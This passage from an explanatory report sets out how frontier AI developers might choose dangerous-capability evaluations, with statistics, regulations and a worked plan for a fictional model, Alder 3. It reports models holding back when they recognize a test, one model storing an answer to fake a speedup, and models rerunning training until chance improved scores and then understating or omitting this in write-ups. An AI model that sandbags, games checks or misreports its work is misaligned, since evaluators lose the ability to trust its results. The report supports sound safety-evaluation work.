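More tests also produce more false alarms. If 20 independent tests each wrongly flag a harmless model 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Staff who see false alarms in about two of three releases may get used to explaining alarms away, including the real ones. With 20 highly correlated tests, a false alarm in any given release would be less likely, but only because they are nearly the same test.

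The usual statistical remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each of the 20 tests could wrongly flag a harmless model only about 0.26% of the time. This makes real dangers easier to miss. Suppose only one test measures the dangerous ability and detects it 80% of the time at the original mark. If chance errors in the scores are normally distributed, that test will detect the ability only 38% of the time at the stricter mark.

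Repeating the flagged tests works better than using stricter marks. If the developer keeps the original marks and reruns each flagged test on new items, a harmless model raises a confirmed false alarm only if it exceeds the same mark twice, which happens 0.25% of the time for each test. Across the 20 tests, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is about 5%, the same as with the stricter marks. Repeating the tests detects the dangerous ability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the time. For a harmless model, the developer repeats only one of the 20 tests on average.

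This works only for alarms due to chance. A faulty grader will make the same mistake on new items, so someone also has to read the flagged answers.

### Choosing tests claim by claim

A developer can use these results to build an evaluation portfolio, starting with a list of the claims that its release decision depends on. For example, the case for releasing a model without extra cybersecurity safeguards might depend on two claims: that the model can't break into well-defended systems on its own, and that testers came close to bringing out its full ability. Both are decisive, because the decision would change if either were false. The portfolio doesn't need to test whether the model writes tidy code, because the result wouldn't change the decision.

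Each decisive claim needs at least two kinds of evidence, different enough that no single likely mistake would undermine both. This applies mainly to claims that a model can't do something, since one well-documented success is enough to show that it can. The table covers the case of a developer that already has one set of questions and wants a second source of evidence.

| Mistake in the first question set | Second question set | Expert red teaming | Uplift trial |
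|---|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked into the training data | May share it | Unlikely to share it | Unlikely to share it |
| The developer's team wrote a poor prompt | Likely to share it | Less likely, as experts write their own | Less likely, as participants write their own |
| The model refused to answer | Likely to share it | Likely to share it | Likely to share it |
| The model recognized the test and held back | Likely to share it | May share it | May share it |

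The bottom two rows show that variety isn't always enough. To deal with refusals, the developer has to use a helpful-only version of the model in every test. Test recognition is harder to remove, so the developer should measure its effect separately.

Two distinct evaluations are a practical minimum, with no deeper justification. In the earlier example, one unaffected test lowered the joint miss rate to 3.7%, and adding another that erred independently would lower it to about 1%. For the most severe harms, the additional test could be worth the expense.

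Beyond this minimum, a developer should add a test only if a plausible result would change the decision. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever the probability that a model is dangerous is above 5%, and a low score on a test divides the odds of danger by seven, as in the earlier example. If the probability is 20% now, a low score would bring it below 5%, so the test could change the decision. If the probability is 40%, a low score would reduce it only to about 9%. The developer would add safeguards whatever the result, so it might as well add them now.

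The developer should also consider tests in combination. If the probability starts at 40%, two low scores from independent tests would reduce it to about 1%, so the pair might be worth running even though neither test is worth running alone. The developer can stop testing when no plausible result from any affordable test or combination of tests would change what the developer does.

By this rule, several existing tests are hard to justify as part of a release decision. Three of Anthropic's automated biology tests on Mythos 5.1 concerned a threshold that the company already treated the model as having reached. Their scores may help track progress, but they could hardly have changed the classification.

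The stopping rule has an important weakness, since it covers only dangers someone has thought to list. A developer should therefore set aside some time for open-ended exploration, in which people look for anything unexpected. If they find a new ability that matters, the developer should add it to the list as a claim.

The same rule determines when to retire a test. If every frontier model now scores near the top, another high score won't change the decision, and the time is better spent elsewhere. The test may still be useful for weaker models, though. Lin and Lin (2026) point out in *Balance of Benchmarks* that a benchmark too easy for the leading models may still distinguish those that score near zero on a harder one. They also found that ranking models with a wide pool of benchmarks predicted their order on unseen benchmarks slightly better than ranking them with a curated set of ten (a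 correlation of 0.839 versus 0.804). A developer could drop an easy test for its flagship and keep it for its small models, as long as every decisive claim about the flagship still has two kinds of evidence.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed public rules, but it does not set a minimum number of evaluations or require a particular mix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must run state-of-the-art evaluations for each serious risk they identify, including open-ended testing aimed at finding unexpected behaviour. The Code lists question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies among the possible methods.

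Some of its other provisions are similar to the method above. Signatories must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. They don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

The Code also addresses shared causes of failure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that minimize deception by the model and underestimation of its capabilities, and that match what likely attackers could do. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), unless the model is about as safe as one already shown to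 be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show how a test works but not to check its results. If a model cheated or refused in 10% of its attempts, five samples would include at least one such case only 41% of the time.

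California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, puts more weight on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not specify a number of evaluations either.

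Company frameworks usually leave the choice of tests to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum says developers select the most appropriate kind of assessment for each model. Its account of the frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI mentions no minimum number of tests.

A developer could meet a legal minimum number of evaluations without learning much. If required to run 20, it could run 20 similar question sets, which are equivalent to about 1.2 independent tests if their scores correlate at 0.8. Regulators could instead require the developer to list its decisive claims, the two or more kinds of evidence for each, and the mistakes that could affect all of that evidence. Outside evaluators could then look for mistakes missing from the list.

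## A worked plan for testing one capability

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Alder 3 and wants to know whether it can carry out a machine learning research project without expert help. The model, the developer, the budget and all the results below are made up. Only the prices and facts with a named source are real.

The developer has six weeks and 600 hours of expert time. METR (2026) assumed $150 an hour for expert machine learning labour when it compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. At that rate, the 600 hours would cost $90,000.

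### The decision and the threshold

The developer has to decide whether to release Alder 3 with its standard safeguards or to add tighter security around the model's weights and require human approval for any research the model runs by itself. In each attempt, Alder 3 gets a broad research question and six days to write a paper. It reaches the capability threshold if experts would accept the paper for a leading conference in at least 40% of attempts.

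The threshold is a success rate rather than a single success because the developer is worried about many copies working unattended. The 40% figure is a judgment, and another developer might choose a lower one.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Alder 3 can reach the threshold only if all five claims in the table are true.

| Claim | Short automated tests | Blind expert comparisons | Six-day projects |
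|---|---|---|---|
| Implements known methods | **Test:** 36 coding tasks | Empty: code checks this more cheaply | **Test** |
| Designs sound experiments | Empty: no answer key exists | **Test:** 40 experiment plans | **Test** |
| Notices its own errors | **Test:** 60 planted faults | Empty: the testers already know the answers | **Test** |
| Picks worthwhile problems | Empty: no answer key exists | **Test:** 40 proposals | **Partial test:** the developer supplies the broad question |
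| Works for days without help | Empty: the tasks last 12 hours at most | Empty: a short document can't show this | **Test:** two different scaffolds |

The plan has no uplift trial because a trial would measure what people achieve with the model, and the question is what the model achieves without them. The last claim has only one kind of evidence, so a second team builds its own scaffold, and each scaffold runs half of the projects.

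All the tests use a helpful-only version of Alder 3, and the developer measures the effect of test recognition separately.

### The short tests

The coding tasks come from the suite that Li and colleagues used, and the developer runs each one three times. Li and colleagues estimate an average cost of about $90 a run for Claude Opus 4.7, so 108 runs would cost about $9,700. The seven models they tested averaged between 0.50 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer sets its threshold at 0.60 and cancels the six-day projects if Alder 3 scores lower and the logs show no refusals or broken tools.

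A high score doesn't change the developer's estimate, because a model can be good at these tasks without being original. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, each model's best for each task, and found only three novel approaches. Experts also spend 20 hours looking for false successes. In one of the original runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to speed up a calculation, but it had stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it once the timing began.

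To plant the faults, experts add one mistake to the record of each of 60 small projects that Alder 3 ran. One example is a token limit so low that many answers come back empty. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI saw GPT-6 Astra report the effect of such a limit as a finding. Another example is a bug that makes a good idea look bad. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 unattended runs of a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In those runs, weaker models treated their own crashes as proof that an idea didn't work.

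Alder 3 fails if it catches fewer than 30 of the 60 faults, or if it reports a fault in more than five of 20 unaltered records. A planted mistake may be easier to spot than one the model made through its own misunderstanding, so the experts also look for uncorrected errors in the logs of the six-day projects.

Each expert comparison pairs a document by Alder 3 with one by a human researcher, in the same template and at the same length. In one set of 40 pairs, both wrote an experiment plan for the same question. In the other set, both were given only a broad topic and proposed a project. Three experts choose the better document in each pair without knowing who wrote it, and the majority decides. Alder 3 fails a set if it wins 14 pairs or fewer, which would happen about 4% of the time if it were as good as the researchers.

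### The six-day projects

The projects follow the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. For each of eight unpublished papers, its authors write a research question, without hinting at promising approaches, and help set the computing budget. Alder 3 attempts each question once, since the developer learns more from new questions than from repeated attempts at the same ones.

Unpublished questions are necessary because a model may remember a published answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. The best model that hadn't seen the paper achieved 15% of the paper's gain. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably been trained on the paper, scored higher by partly rebuilding the paper's method.

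Before anyone grades Alder 3's papers, engineers repeat each main experiment with new random seeds, and a paper whose result disappears counts as rejected. Both models that Owen and Bye first tested had rerun nearly identical training until chance produced a better score. One barely mentioned this in its write-up and the other left it out. In METR's study, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting.

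The original paper's author and an outside expert then each spend 12 hours on a paper and decide whether they would accept it. If they disagree, the developer can pay for a third opinion.

Alder 3's threshold is a success rate, so every project has to run to the end and count toward that rate. Stopping weak projects early would save money, but it suits tests that look for the best a model can do. Prime Intellect, for example, started at least three runs for most models and, after 24 hours, continued only the best one if it looked promising.

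### Hours, money and order

| Work | Calculation | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing research questions | 8 × 3 hours | 24 |
| Reading coding runs | Fixed | 20 |
| Planting faults | 60 × 40 minutes | 40 |
| Comparing experiment plans | 40 pairs × 3 experts × 30 minutes | 60 |
| Comparing proposals | 40 pairs × 3 experts × 30 minutes | 60 |
| Grading papers | 8 papers × 2 experts × 12 hours | 192 |
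| Reading project logs | 8 × 12 hours | 96 |
| Reserve | | 108 |
| Total | | 600 |

Twelve hours is not enough to read a six-day log, so a model judge first picks out the passages that need an expert.

Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use per project. If experiments cost another $3,000 per project, eight projects and two dry runs come to $60,000, and the whole plan costs about $160,000. The allowance for experiments may be too low. In most of METR's six runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the total cost, and at that ratio they would cost $7,000 to $27,000 per project. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, but long runs can still be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's C compiler at about $20,000.

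The cheap tests come first, so in week 1 the developer writes down its marks, does the dry runs and starts the coding tasks. Experts handle the planted faults and the comparisons in week 2. All eight projects run at the same time in week 3, and experts grade the papers in week 4. Week 5 is for any extra tests, and week 6 is for the decision.

### What each result would lead to

The developer also writes down its assumptions, starting with a 20% probability that Alder 3 has reached the threshold. It expects an acceptance rate of 40% for papers by models at the threshold and 10% for papers by models below it. It also expects a quarter of models at the threshold and half of those below it to fail at least one of the three other short tests (faults, plans and proposals). It will add the stricter safeguards if the final probability is above 1/21, or 4.8%, the same cut-off as in the earlier example.

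These assumptions determine the final probability for every combination of results:

| Papers accepted out of 8 | Failed at least one short test | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5%: standard safeguards | 1.4%: standard safeguards |
| 1 | 2.8%: standard safeguards | 8.1%: stricter safeguards |
| 2 | 15%: stricter safeguards | 35%: stricter safeguards |
| 3 | 51%: stricter safeguards | 76%: stricter safeguards |

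More than three accepted papers would also lead to stricter safeguards. The short tests have little weight because a weakness they reveal will often hurt performance on the six-day projects too, and the developer shouldn't count it twice.

Real models can fall between these two groups. A model with a 25% acceptance rate would be below the threshold, but it would still get two or more of the eight papers accepted 63% of the time. The developer would then add safeguards that the model didn't strictly need.

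### Results that conflict

| Test | Alder 3's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 0.88 | Passed |
| Planted faults | Caught 41 of 60; 3 false alarms in 20 | Passed |
| Experiment plans | Won 21 of 40 | Passed |
| Proposals | Won 13 of 40 | Failed |
| Six-day projects | Both experts accepted 1 paper and rejected 5; they split over 2 | Undecided |

A model can be excellent at improving a program and poor at choosing what to study, so the coding score and the proposals don't really conflict. The experts' disagreements are harder to interpret.

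All three experts agreed on only 16 of the 40 pairs of proposals, when random votes would have produced about 10 such pairs. Random votes would also push Alder 3's total towards 20 wins, so this kind of noise probably made the weakness look smaller than it is. A preference shared by all three experts could still have biased the result.

Two split papers is about as many as the developer should have expected. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In both of Alder 3's splits, the original author rejected the paper and the outside expert accepted it. The author may have favoured their own approach to the question or noticed flaws that the outsider missed.

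### Which extra test is worth buying

The final count is one, two or three accepted papers, depending on the two split papers, and the corresponding probability is 2.8%, 15% or 51%. The developer has a third expert review each split paper, because this would take 24 hours and could change the decision. It chooses outside experts and doesn't show them the earlier verdicts.

An AI reviewer would cost much less, but nobody knows whether it could recognize an acceptable paper. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. Both final papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether that reviewer can tell good work from bad. More coding tasks would also waste money, because Alder 3 is already far above the mark.

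The third experts accept one paper and reject the other. That makes two accepted papers out of eight and a probability of 15%, which calls for stricter safeguards.

The developer has 84 hours left. Two more experts could read all 40 pairs of proposals in 40 hours, but the probability would either stay at 15% or rise to 35%, and the decision would be the same in both cases. This test would have been worth running if the third experts had rejected both papers, because the probability would then have been either 2.8% or 8.1%, and that difference could have changed the decision.

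More six-day projects could in principle clear the model. Each further rejection multiplies the odds by two-thirds, so four in a row would bring the probability below 4.8%. Each project needs 39 expert hours, and the developer has enough hours for only two. Two rejections would leave the probability at about 7%, so the developer doesn't run these projects either.

The developer therefore releases Alder 3 with the stricter safeguards. The 20% starting probability was a guess, but any starting probability above about 7% would have led to the same decision. The developer can run four more projects after the release and remove the extra safeguards if experts reject all four papers.

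### A smaller plan for a small upgrade

Now suppose Alder 3 is only slightly stronger than its predecessor, Alder 2, which went through the full plan two months earlier. Experts accepted none of Alder 2's eight papers, and it failed only the proposals test. These results left a probability of 0.5%. The developer thinks a small upgrade might raise this to 3%, which is already low enough for standard safeguards, so the tests only need to check whether Alder 3 is more capable than expected.

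| Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Reading coding runs | 20 |
| Comparing Alder 3's proposals with Alder 2's | 60 |
| Two six-day projects, at 39 hours each | 78 |
| Reserve | 42 |
| Total | 200 |

The developer drops the planted-fault and experiment-plan tests because Alder 2 passed both, and a slightly stronger model probably would too. It keeps the proposals test because choosing problems was Alder 2's known weakness, and an improvement there could matter more than the small overall gain suggests. It also runs the coding tasks on both models under the same settings to check that the upgrade is small.

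Alder 3 would go back to the full plan after any one of three results: a coding score more than 0.05 above Alder 2's, 26 or more wins in the 40 pairs, or one accepted paper. If the two models were equally good, Alder 3 would win 26 or more pairs only about 4% of the time. One accepted paper out of two would raise the probability from 3% to about 8%, while two rejections would lower it to about 1.4%.

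The smaller plan takes a third of the expert hours and about three weeks. But the 3% estimate assumes only one small upgrade since the last fully tested model. If Alder 4 and Alder 5 are also small upgrades, the developer should run the full plan again for Alder 5.
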